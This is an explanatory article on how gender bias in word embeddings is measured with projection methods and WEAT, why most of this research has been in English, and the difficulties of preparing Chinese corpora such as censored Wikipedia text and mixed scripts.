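# Measuring bias in word embeddings in Chinese and other languages, and why most of the work has been in English

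## How bias in word embeddings is measured, and what the method assumes about a language

A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for a word. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, called a corpus, by tracking which words occur near which others, so words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. Software can then use the vectors for tasks that depend on meaning, such as web search and the automatic reading of CVs (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). Their paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, is famous for the observation that the vectors pick up stereotypes along with meanings. In an English embedding learned from news articles, the vector for "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", and the reverse is true for "captain".

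Researchers call this bias, and they have two standard ways to measure it. Both appeared in 2016 and were developed on English text. They rely on some features of English, so they may not measure the same thing in Chinese, Spanish or Turkish.

The word "bias" has a fairly narrow sense here. The distances from "nurse" to "woman" and from "nurse" to "man" differ, which suggests bias because nothing in the definition of "nurse" mentions gender. Closeness to "woman" alone would not show bias, as Bolukbasi and colleagues point out, since "nurse" also lies fairly close to "man" and all three words are about humans. Nearly all of this work treats gender as having two values.

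### From neighbouring words to vectors

Word2vec is the program that made embeddings popular. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways of training it, and one of them, the continuous bag-of-words model (CBOW), is enough to show the principle. The program moves through the corpus one word at a time. It hides the current word, averages the vectors of the four words before it and the four after it, and uses the average to predict the hidden word. The model is called a "bag" of words because the order of the eight neighbours makes no difference.

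Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, works through the arithmetic. Every word has two vectors, an input vector for its appearances as a neighbour and an output vector for its appearances as a candidate for the gap. To score a candidate, the program multiplies the averaged neighbours with the candidate's output vector, number by number, and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product, written with a dot. If h is the average of the neighbours and u(w) the output vector of the word w, then the predicted probability of w is

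p(w) = exp(u(w) · h) / Σ exp(u(j) · h),

where the sum runs over every word j in the vocabulary. The program now compares its prediction with the word that really stood there. It moves the output vector of the right word a little towards h, moves the output vectors of words it had overrated a little away, and adjusts the neighbours' input vectors to match. Rong's picture for this is a set of strings that pull on the vectors of words that occur together, with the pull depending on how strongly they co-occur. After many rounds the vectors settle.

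When the program predicts the missing word "nurse" in "the nurse said she would be late", "she" is one of the neighbouring words, and training moves the vectors for the two words closer together. If the corpus has many more sentences like this with "she" than with "he", the vectors will reflect the difference, even though the program is given no information about women or hospitals beyond the text. The program also doesn't identify words itself. It assigns one vector to each distinct unit in the text it receives, so "man" has the same vector as a noun, a verb and an exclamation. These embeddings are called static because a word's vector is the same in every sentence, unlike in the contextual models that came later.

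To compare two vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths do not affect it. If both vectors have length 1, it equals their dot product.

Differences between vectors also carry meaning. In an example from Mikolov and colleagues, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is closest to the vector for "queen". So the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and researchers can measure how far any other word lies in that direction.

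### The gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues took a word2vec embedding that Google had trained on news, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. They kept 26,377 of the more frequent lower-case entries and scaled each vector to length 1. Then they subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she". Much of what the two words share (both are singular pronouns for people) cancels out, leaving a vector that points from "he" to "she". A word's gender score is its projection on that vector, meaning the dot product of the word's vector with the difference vector scaled to length 1. A positive score is female. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, subtract "she" from "he", so a positive score is male. The choice is arbitrary, but a reader comparing studies has to check which order each one uses.

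The occupations "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end of the list, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male end. To compare the scores with people's views, Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten American crowd workers rate each occupation as stereotypically female, male or neutral. The scores and ratings agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.51. The scores agreed much better, at 0.81, with those from a second embedding, even though it was trained on different text with a different method, GloVe, which fits vectors to counts of how often words occur together.

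Researchers measure bias with vectors, rather than by simply counting how often "nurse" occurs next to "female" and "male", because people write down what is unusual. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so a plain count would wrongly associate nursing with men.

A direction based on a single pair of words is unreliable because a word like "man" has many meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also computed a direction from ten "defining pairs". Three are pairs of pronouns (she–he, herself–himself and her–his), one is a pair of names (Mary–John), and the other six are girl–boy, woman–man, gal–guy, female–male, mother–father and daughter–son. They subtracted the midpoint of each pair from both of its words, then applied principal component analysis to the resulting differences. The first principal component, g, is the unit-length direction that accounts for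 as much of the variation in these differences as a single direction can. In the English data it accounted for most of the variance, far more than any other component, which is why g is read as "gender", though this reading fails in Chinese.

With g in hand, the bias of a whole embedding is an average over a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c.

|N| is the number of words in the set, and the exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1 every lean counts in proportion to its size, and with c = 0 any lean at all counts fully. For 327 occupations and c = 1 the result was 0.08. Somebody has to decide what goes into N, of course. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female" and "husband", picked out 218 gender-specific words by hand, and used a classifier to extend the list to the full vocabulary. Everything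 else counted as neutral. They say openly that the choice is subjective.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The second measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are faster when a category pairs things they already connect, such as flowers with pleasant words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced WEAT, which replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. *Science* published the work in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

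WEAT needs four lists of words: two equally long lists of targets, X and Y (say career words and family words), and two lists of attributes, A and B (say male names and female names). For each target word w, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B.

It is positive if w lies closer to the A words. The test statistic adds up the associations in X and subtracts those in Y:

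S = Σ s(x, A, B) over X − Σ s(y, A, B) over Y.

The effect size puts the gap between the two target lists in units of spread:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y.

The effect size can be no larger than 2. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Finally, a permutation test checks whether random groupings of the same target words would give as large an S. The test pools the target lists X and Y, splits the pool into two equal halves in every possible way, and computes S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose S is larger than the S of the original lists. Two lists of eight words each allow 12,870 splits.

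With GloVe vectors from 840 billion words of web text, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that female names were closer to family and male names closer to career, with an effect size of d = 1.81. Female words were associated with the arts over mathematics (d = 1.06) and over science (d = 1.24). As a check, they applied the same method to a harmless case, the association of flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and found d = 1.50. The association of an occupation's name with female words also correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in United States labour statistics. This shows that part of what is called bias is an accurate record of which jobs women and men do.

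An effect size describes variation among people in psychology but variation among words in WEAT, so Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that the two can't be compared. Their career result of 1.81 therefore doesn't mean that the embedding is more sexist than the people in the original experiment, whose effect size was 0.72.

### Both measures on an invented example

Suppose training gave each word a vector of only two numbers, with these invented values: she = (0.8, 0.6), he = (−0.6, 0.8), woman = (0.6, 0.8), man = (−0.8, 0.6). Each vector has length 1.

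"She" minus "he" is (1.4, −0.2), or (0.99, −0.14) after scaling to length 1. "Woman" minus "man" is (1.4, 0.2), which points in a slightly different direction. Principal component analysis over both pairs gives g = (1, 0), because the second components cancel, and g accounts for 98% of the variance. For WEAT, A is {she, woman} and B is {he, man}. The table shows the scores of four invented occupation vectors, with positive meaning female throughout.

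| Word | Vector | Projection, she–he only | Projection, both pairs | WEAT association s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| librarian | (0.20, 0.98) | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| captain | (0, 1) | −0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| engineer | (−0.28, 0.96) | −0.41 | −0.28 | −0.39 |

"Captain" scores as male if the direction comes from "she" and "he" alone, and as neutral if it comes from both pairs, although its vector is the same in each case. With c = 1 and the direction from both pairs, the DirectBias of the four words is (0.28 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.28) / 4 = 0.19.

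The last two columns are proportional to each other. When all vectors have length 1, the association s is the dot product of the word with the average of A minus the average of B. WEAT therefore contains its own gender direction, computed by averaging, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues use principal components. The main difference is that a projection gives a score for each word, while WEAT tests one hypothesis about two groups of words.

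Let X be {nurse, librarian} and Y be {captain, engineer}. The mean association is 0.336 in X and −0.196 in Y, and the standard deviation over the four words is 0.303, so the effect size is d = 0.532 / 0.303 = 1.76. The effect size measures how cleanly the two groups separate, not how far apart they are, so a large value can come from small differences. If every association in the table were a tenth of its size, d would still be 1.76, because the spread would shrink as well. For the permutation test, four words allow six divisions, and none of the others has a larger S than the real one. This gives p = 0 by the formula, or 1/6 if the real division is counted, so the p-value means very little with lists this short.

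### Where the measures mislead

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that WEAT overestimates bias under some conditions. Their argument covers GloVe and skip-gram, the second of word2vec's training methods. In outline, if a word is equally associated with "man" and "woman" in the corpus, its dot products with the two are equal in an ideal embedding. But the cosine also divides by the lengths of the vectors for "man" and "woman", and length depends on how frequent a word is. A neutral word therefore gets a nonzero score unless "man" and "woman" are equally frequent. For the same reason, the cosine in DirectBias can overstate an association. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the problem often goes unnoticed, because "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common in most corpora. This applies to the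 English pairs, so anyone who translates the list has to check the frequencies again.

They also showed that when each target list has only one word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, whatever the words are. By choosing the attribute words, they could make "door" significantly more male than "curtain" (with "masculine" and "feminine") or significantly more female (with "man" and "woman"). Longer lists are harder to manipulate this way, but the choice of words can still decide the result. They propose instead using the dot product of a word's vector with the gender direction, without scaling the word's vector to length 1.

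Researchers still use WEAT and keep trying to fix its flaws. Word vectors don't spread evenly over all directions, so *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) evens out the space before running the test. A more basic worry is whether WEAT scores predict bias in real applications. According to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), WEAT began as a way to show that embeddings reproduce a psychological finding, and people only later started to treat it as a predictor of bias, without much argument for doing so. The paper compared the scores with bias in real applications and found that the two did not correlate.

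A different weakness of the gender direction is that it can miss gender associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues also used it for debiasing, by subtracting each neutral word's component along g so that its projection became zero. Gonen and Goldberg then took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly before debiasing, half towards male and half towards female, and used a standard algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original male and female groups with 92.5% accuracy, against 99.9% before debiasing. In a second test, a classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words correctly predicted the original leaning of 88.9% of 4,000 others. After debiasing, "nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but its vector is still close to those of "receptionist" and "caregiver". A projection of zero is therefore weak evidence that a word has no gender association,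 though a high projection is decent evidence that it has one.

### Three kinds of gender

The description above refers to male and female words without defining which words those are. Linguists distinguish several kinds of gender, and the terms below follow *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019).

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes with which other words must agree. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, gives the German phrase "ein schöner Storch" (a beautiful stork), where the adjective takes a masculine ending because "Storch" is a masculine noun, whatever the bird's sex. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or the Chinese 爸爸 (dad). An expression has referential gender when it refers to somebody and identifies that person as male or female, as "she" does when it refers to a particular woman. A word can have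 lexical gender without referential gender. In "Every son loves his parents", "son" is lexically masculine and takes the pronoun "his", but it doesn't refer to any actual son.

English has lexical and referential gender but, on the usual view, no grammatical gender. The form of a word rarely marks its lexical gender; *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) names the endings in "policeman" and "waitress" as exceptions. These features make stereotypes easier to measure, because only a small share of words carry gender by definition (218 of the 26,377 that Bolukbasi and colleagues kept), and any lean toward one gender in the other nouns must come from how people use them.

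### What the English method takes for granted

Bolukbasi and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that researchers study other languages, especially those with grammatical gender. The procedure that they and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues developed makes at least five assumptions about a language.

1. Spaces separate words. CBOW needs to know where one unit stops and the next begins, and in English the printer has mostly settled that. The fit is imperfect even there: Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had no vectors for phrases and had to turn "chemical engineer" into "engineer". Chinese text has no spaces between words at all, so somebody must divide it before training can start, or else train on single characters.

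2. "He" and "she" are different words. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose this pair because both words are frequent and have few other senses. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both. Mandarin has one spoken form and two written ones, 他 and 她.

3. An occupation has one form. "Nurse" has one vector and therefore one score. Spanish has "enfermero" for a man and "enfermera" for a woman, and Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, note that each naturally leans to its own side, which is no stereotype.

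4. Nouns have no gender class. In Spanish "agua" (water) is feminine, and the words around a noun often take endings to match its class. Since embeddings learn from surrounding words, grammar can get into the gender score of a noun that has nothing to do with people.

5. The test words mean the same to every reader. The WEAT lists contain names such as Amy, Lisa, Greg and Jeff, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) catalogues them as a resource for auditing English embeddings. Names travel badly. "Andrea" is a man in Italy and a woman in Germany, and many Chinese and Turkish first names fit either sex, as Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, remark. Ordinary words cause trouble too: *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) reports changes to the lists because some entries had no meaningful Dutch translation, and Dutch is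 about as close to English as a test could hope for. The choice of what to test for is just as local. An expert in the United States, to take the example in *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018), may never think of checking Indian surnames for caste.

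## Why most of the research has been done in English

By 2021, five years after Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested studying other languages, research on gender bias had grown quickly, but most of it was still about English. Stańczak and Augenstein searched the main conference archives up to June 2021 and collected 304 papers on gender bias in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They counted 83 such papers for 2019 and 107 for 2020 in the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. Most of the research covered a single language, predominantly English or one of a few others with plenty of digital text and software, such as Chinese and Spanish. They list this as one of the field's four main limitations. They give no count per language, so their survey doesn't show exactly how much of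 the research was about English.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023) examined 90 bias tests from 77 papers in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* and found that 78 of the tests (87%) covered only English. Of the other 12, only two included a language that is not well supplied with data. These tests probe language models with written prompts, so the figure is a close stand-in for research on static embeddings, not a direct measure of it.

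The rest of NLP also mostly studies English, though the share depends on how papers are counted. Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction*, hand-labelled the languages studied in a random sample of 431 papers from many years of the ACL's online archive. English appears in 204 (47%), Chinese in 58 (13%), Japanese in 43 and German in 42. Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, used a language model to sort 7,906 papers from 2023 to 2025 by the languages they study. It labelled 6,152 (78%) as studying English alone and 178 (2%) as studying Chinese alone.

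These two results look inconsistent, since every paper about English alone also includes English. The difference in years may explain part of the gap, and the treatment of papers that name no language probably explains another part. English is the language authors most easily leave unnamed, because they take it for granted. Barkhordar and colleagues count a paper that names no language as English if it uses a well-known English dataset. Gagnier and Kirubakaran report that their two annotators agreed less about English than about Chinese (0.69 against 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and they cite an earlier finding that only half of ACL papers clearly state which language they study.

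By the higher count, English is only slightly more dominant in bias tests than in NLP as a whole. Safety research on language models is also mostly in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were exclusively in English. So the causes are probably mostly general to NLP and only partly specific to gender or embeddings.

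All of these figures describe research published in English. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues searched only in English and say that this may have exaggerated the skew. Gagnier and Kirubakaran excluded papers written in other languages. A study of Chinese embeddings published in a Chinese-language journal would be missing from both counts.

### Ready-made text, vectors and tests

The simplest explanation is convenience. Both 2016 studies used vectors that others had already trained on English text. Anyone repeating them in Bengali had to find a large corpus, train the vectors and write the word lists. Wikipedia, a common source for such corpora, is far bigger in English than in most languages.

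Test materials were just as unevenly spread across languages. Stańczak and Augenstein list eleven common datasets for detecting gender bias and report that most exist only in English. The exceptions test machine translation, which requires a second language, and that language is often one with many resources, such as Spanish or German.

The imbalance in resources between English and other languages is well documented, but the evidence that it steered researchers towards English is indirect. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reviews 189 papers on AI bias from a ten-year period, 151 of which deal with gender. Researchers who explain this choice most often say that gender is among the easiest biases to study, because large datasets with gender labels already exist. If researchers choose which bias to study based on the available data, they plausibly choose languages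 the same way, but the review didn't examine that.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also noticed that tests in other languages score a model's sentences for sentiment or "regard" less often than English tests do, and they suggest that the scoring software may be missing outside English. Regard is the attitude a sentence expresses towards a group. A sentence saying that a group likes partying, for example, has positive sentiment but may show low regard.

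Reusing word lists prolongs the early lead of English, because researchers can easily copy a published English list, while someone has to create a Turkish list before others can reuse it. In 66% of the 90 tests, the prompts came from the paper itself or from an earlier paper. Some of this borrowing was careless. One paper reused the word "schoolgirl" from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had paired it with "schoolboy" to find a gender direction, although its sexual connotations make it a poor stand-in for women in general.

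A shortage of text can't fully explain the focus on English, however. Google trained its language model PaLM on many languages but tested it for bias only in English. Google had the multilingual text and the model, but lacked either tests in the other languages or the habit of looking for them. Chinese also has an enormous amount of digital text, yet papers on English alone outnumber papers on Chinese alone by about 35 to 1, according to a count by Barkhordar and colleagues.

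### Human data to check the scores against

An embedding score means little until researchers compare it with something outside the embedding. For the 2016 studies of English, psychological tests, labour statistics and crowd workers were already available.

English also had lexica, which are long lists of words with a score for each. Stańczak and Augenstein describe the eight most popular in gender-bias research, all in English. Four score how masculine or feminine words are. The longest of these has 10,000 words and draws on film scripts. It gives "bride" a score of 0.84 on a scale from −1 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine). The other four cover emotional qualities, or the power and agency that a word implies.

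This clearly made English easier to work on, but it doesn't explain as well why researchers left other languages alone. Ratings are not that hard to collect, and Bolukbasi and colleagues needed only a handful of crowd workers per occupation. Many countries also publish official statistics, and some later tests in other languages use national job-market data. A missing lexicon probably delayed such studies more than it prevented them.

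### Methods built around English grammar

The 2016 methods also need more work in languages whose grammar differs from English. One popular way to reduce bias is to copy every sentence in the training text and swap the gender, so that "My son plays with a car" also appears as "My daughter plays with a car". In English, a program can make most of these swaps using a list of word pairs such as son–daughter. In Spanish or German, articles and adjectives have to change along with the noun, so the program must also analyse the sentence and inflect the affected words again. Researchers have built such a program, but Stańczak and Augenstein note that it cannot handle more complex sentences in which several expressions refer to the same person. They also report that a debiasing method that works in English may be ineffective in German.

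These examples show that grammar makes it harder to move a method to another language, but not that researchers stayed with English for this reason. A grammar that breaks the English method can also encourage research on other languages, because it gives linguists something new to publish about, as it did for Zhou and colleagues in their paper on languages with grammatical gender.

### The cost of people who know the language

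A bias test needs people who can tell whether a translated sentence sounds natural and whether the stereotype in it exists locally. The best evidence that this requirement stops research comes from *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a language model for 34 European languages. Its developers ran no systematic checks for toxicity, political bias or fairness between languages, and they explain that most established bias tests exist only in English. They declined to use English datasets based on American culture, "as Europeans are not Americans", and they consider machine translation unreliable because stereotypes vary between cultures. They say proper tests would need experts on the stereotypes, politics and social issues for each of the 34 languages, which they call a major research task.

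This team is explaining an omission in its own work, so it has some interest in making the task sound large, but its reasoning holds up. Machine translation has made the words easy to translate, but somebody who knows Latvia still has to judge whether a Latvian reader would recognise the stereotype. English-speaking researchers usually skip this step because they trust their own judgment. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that most English tests have an unstated American or Western setting.

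### Peer review

Researchers who work on languages other than English have long complained that reviewers hold the choice of language against them. Barkhordar and colleagues tried to measure this bias, which they call language-of-study bias and define as treating a paper differently because of the language it studies rather than its scientific merit. The bias can be negative, as when a reviewer faults a paper on Korean for not also testing Japanese. It can also favor a paper, as when one reviewer wrote that more work in low-resource languages "is always good" and said nothing about the method.

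At least three NLP researchers judged each of 534 short passages from reviews for three large conferences between 2023 and 2025. They had access to the full paper and the other reviews. Five passages were dropped because nobody could judge them without more context. Of the remaining 529, 73 showed negative bias, 17 showed positive bias and 439 showed none. Agreement between the judges was substantial but far from perfect (0.68, where 1 is complete agreement).

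They then gave six language models the same task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a macro F1 of 87.37 out of 100. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and "macro" means the three labels count equally. Random guessing scores 33. Finally, they ran Gemini over 15,645 reviews. The table gives the results, and the percentages in its last column are calculated from their counts.

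| What the paper studies | Reviews | Any biased comment | Negative comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 45 (0.37%) | 43 (0.35%) |
| One other language | 676 | 100 (14.79%) | 71 (10.5%) |
| Chinese only (part of the row above) | 352 | 37 (10.51%) | 31 (8.8%) |
| Several named languages | 1,913 | 80 (4.18%) | 51 (2.7%) |
| Several languages, not named | 595 | 2 (0.34%) | 1 (0.2%) |

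The main comparison is 14.79% against 0.37%, a ratio of about 40. The first figure includes undeserved praise, so the ratio for negative comments alone is nearer 30. Chinese has the most reliable figure of any language other than English. Most of the others have fewer than 50 reviews each, and the 25% for Bengali is based on 24 reviews.

The most common complaint in the 73 hand-labelled negative passages (62%) was that the paper did not show that its results hold in other languages, a claim the paper never made. One reviewer objected that a method was "only tested in Chinese, not for other unsegmented languages". Other reviewers played down the paper's impact (16%), questioned why anyone would choose that language (12%), or wanted results in English as proof (9%).

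The ratio of 40 is much less reliable than it looks because of how the classifier decides what counts as bias. Its instructions start with the paper's scope. If the title and abstract limit the paper to particular languages, a demand for more languages can count as bias. If the paper claims to be general or doesn't state its limits, the same demand counts as fair criticism and the classifier stops there. Suppose two papers propose a way to measure gender bias, one "in Chinese word embeddings" and the other "in word embeddings", tested on English. If a reviewer tells both to try more languages, only the comment on the Chinese paper can count as biased. Many papers on English never name the language, so the rule almost guarantees that the classifier will rarely find bias against them. Some items on the classifier's list, such as treating English results as a required check on a paper about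 another language, can't apply to an English paper.

Comparing only the complaint that both groups receive, the demand for more languages, removes part of this effect. By the study's breakdown, this demand accounts for about 40 of the negative comments on English papers and about 45 of those on papers about one other language. That is roughly 0.3% of reviews of English papers and 6.7% of reviews of the others, a ratio of about 20. The rule about scope still affects this comparison. Removing its effect would require a count of every request for more languages, whatever the reviewed paper says about its limits, and Barkhordar and colleagues don't report one.

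Judging a paper by its own stated aims is a sensible standard of fairness, but it may hide some of the favouritism researchers were looking for. A reviewer who doesn't object when a paper presents a method as general after testing it only on English is being lenient. A classifier that detects biased comments will miss this leniency because the reviewer has made no comment about it.

The figure for other languages is informative even without the comparison, because if the classifier is about right, roughly one in ten reviews of a paper on a single language other than English criticises it unfairly for that choice. The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. Barkhordar and colleagues chose difficult passages for the labelled set, and 17% of them were biased, while Gemini found bias in only about 1.5% of the full set of reviews. When bias is that rare, even a few false alarms per thousand reviews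 matter. On the labelled passages, however, Gemini missed bias more often than it reported bias that wasn't there.

The peer reviews date from 2023 to 2025, so they can't explain why researchers chose English in 2016. They also cover all of NLP, with no separate figure for work on gender bias or embeddings. Most of the public reviews are of accepted papers, so the comments usually did not prevent publication, but the study would miss papers rejected because of such comments. It is unknown whether the comments lowered any scores.

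The study supports the conclusion that a researcher choosing a language today has a reason to prefer English, or at least to add it. That reason is strongest for papers presenting new datasets and tests, the kind of work that other languages need most. Reviews of these papers contained negative bias in 2.19% of cases, against 0.66% for papers presenting new models. Part of this difference may arise because dataset papers more often concern a language other than English.

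### The uneven attention to other languages

Languages other than English have received very unequal attention. In *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) reviewed 106 papers, published up to the end of 2024, on social bias in several languages or in a language other than English. They split every multilingual test by language, which gave 376 single-language tests. Chinese comes first with 30, followed by Spanish (28), French and German (24 each) and Arabic (20). Hindi has 16, Japanese 11, Bengali 8 and Swahili 2. Of the 35 most widely spoken languages in the world, 19 have fewer than ten tests, including Hausa and Javanese, which have none.

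Chinese is therefore relatively well studied in this literature, although its lead is modest (8% of the tests). The 30 Chinese tests should not be read as 30 studies of Chinese word embeddings, for two reasons. First, the 376 tests come from only 124 benchmarks. A benchmark in twenty languages adds twenty to the total, so some of the Chinese tests may be small parts of large multilingual collections. Second, the review is mostly about language models. Only 32 of its 106 papers measure bias in word or sentence vectors, while most of the others look at the text a model generates or the probabilities it gives to words. The review also leaves English out of the count, so it can't be used to work out English's share.

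The ranking fits the amount of data available for each language much better than it fits similarity to English grammar. Gamboa and colleagues sort languages into six classes by how much material is available for NLP, and 70% of the tests are in the top two classes. If grammatical similarity decided which languages researchers test, Dutch should be far ahead of Turkish, but each has eight tests. Chinese leads the list despite its unspaced text, and the next four languages all have grammatical gender, unlike English.

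But a language with plenty of data usually has other advantages. Gamboa and colleagues observe that most of the tests are in languages of economically developed countries, which can pay for both corpora and researchers, so the ranking can't separate the effect of data from the effect of money and staff. Staff may matter a good deal, since in 59 of the 124 benchmarks the researchers did a significant part of the writing or translating themselves. Tests tend to appear where someone who knows the language already works in the field, and more text alone would not change that for Hausa or Javanese.

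Gamboa and colleagues show that the number of papers on bias in languages other than English has been rising, but their share of the research can still fall if English research grows faster. This seems to have happened in the neighbouring field of language-model safety. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) summarises a 2025 survey of nearly 300 publications, which found that the gap between English and other languages was widening and that even well-resourced languages other than English received little attention.

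## Preparing the text and dividing it into words

Chinese has so much digital text that it is easy to find material for training word vectors. Before training, a researcher has to choose which text to use and then how to divide its unspaced characters into words. Either choice can change the gender scores.

### Who writes the text

Wikipedia is the obvious first choice because it is free to download and exists in hundreds of languages. In *Gender Bias and Under-Representation in Natural Language Processing Across Human Languages*, Chen, Mahoney and colleagues (2021) trained word2vec on nine of its language editions as they stood on 20 June 2020. They also compared the number of articles in each edition with the number of native speakers of its language.

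| Language | Articles | Native speakers (millions) | Articles per 1,000 native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2,253,331 | 77.3 | 29.15 |
| German | 2,485,274 | 95.0 | 26.16 |
| English | 6,167,101 | 369.7 | 16.68 |
| Farsi | 747,551 | 70.0 | 10.68 |
| Spanish | 1,629,888 | 463.0 | 3.52 |
| Arabic | 1,067,664 | 310.0 | 3.44 |
| Urdu | 157,475 | 69.0 | 2.28 |
| Chinese | 1,149,477 | 921.5 | 1.25 |
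| Wolof | 1,422 | 5.5 | 0.26 |

English has 13 times as many articles per native speaker as Chinese, and 64 times as many as Wolof, a mainly spoken language of West Africa. The English figure is somewhat too high, because the table counts only native speakers and many people write for the English edition in their second language. For training vectors, the total amount of text matters more than the ratio. Chinese has about 50% more articles than Farsi, although its ratio is only an eighth of Farsi's. But when the ratio is low, the text may represent only a small part of the people who speak the language.

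In Chinese, that part is far from a random sample. The Chinese government blocked the Chinese edition on and off for years, has blocked it completely since May 2015, and later extended the block, which is still in place, to every language, as Yang and Roberts (2021) recount in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*. Some mainland users still edit, but very few people there seem to use the software needed to get round the block. According to Chen, Mahoney and colleagues, the articles are therefore more likely to come from the 40 million or so Chinese speakers in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere. The block may lead those writers to contribute less too. Yang and Roberts cite a study of a 2005 block, which found that users outside the mainland wrote less after losing part of their audience. So a gender score from Chinese Wikipedia is weak evidence about how people write in mainland China.

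Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia owned by the search company Baidu, is open to mainland writers and had 16 million entries by 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Contributors must register under their real names, and Baidu reviews every edit before publishing it. On sensitive subjects, such as national leaders, its rules allow only government media as sources.

News is a third option. *Gender Bias Hidden Behind Chinese Word Embeddings* (Jiao and Luo, 2021) uses a collection of about 375 million words from Sogou, a Chinese search company. The text comes from various Chinese news websites and spans 18 subjects. Most of it comes from news organisations, so it covers what they consider worth reporting.

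The date of the text also matters. Matthews, Chen and colleagues (2021) expanded the nine-language study in *Is Machine Learning Speaking My Language?* and added a small collection of Chinese classics written between 475 BC and 1992. They noticed that 女子, a common word for "woman" in older writing, is less common in modern texts. A list of test words that suits today's news may therefore miss much of what an older corpus contains about women.

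The best evidence that the choice of corpus changes the results comes from political words. Yang and Roberts compared two sets of word2vec vectors that other researchers had trained, one on Baidu Baike and one on Chinese Wikipedia. They adapted WEAT to compare the same target words in two embeddings. A positive effect size means that the words have more favourable associations in the Baidu version. With a general list of positive and negative words as attributes, the effect size was 1.39 for words about the Chinese Communist Party and −0.56 for words about democracy. Some results depended more on the choice of attributes. For words about freedom, the effect size was −0.62 with attributes about stability and chaos, but 0.06 with the general list.

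Yang and Roberts acknowledge that their study can't show that censorship caused the differences, because the two encyclopedias also differ in other ways. The study didn't test gender either. But it does show that embeddings trained by the same method on two large Chinese encyclopedias can have clearly different associations, so "nurse" may not get the same score in both.

An ordinary quality check would probably not reveal such a difference. When Yang and Roberts used the vectors to classify headlines as positive or negative, their best classifier was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu vectors and 81.6% with Wikipedia vectors, but the two versions made different mistakes on headlines about freedom or protest.

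### Two scripts in one corpus

Researchers clean the text before dividing it into words. Jiao and Luo kept only the news content, converted it to a newer character encoding and removed the web formatting. For *Unsupervised Mitigation of Gender Bias by Character Components* (2022), Chen, Li and colleagues took one gigabyte of Chinese Wikipedia and deleted numbers and all non-Chinese characters.

Chinese also has two scripts, which causes a less visible problem. Mainland China and Singapore use simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. Wikipedia contributors can write in either, and the website converts each page to the script the reader prefers, but the underlying text remains mixed. A training program treats simplified 护士 and traditional 護士, which both mean "nurse", as unrelated words, so each gets a vector based on only some of the word's occurrences.

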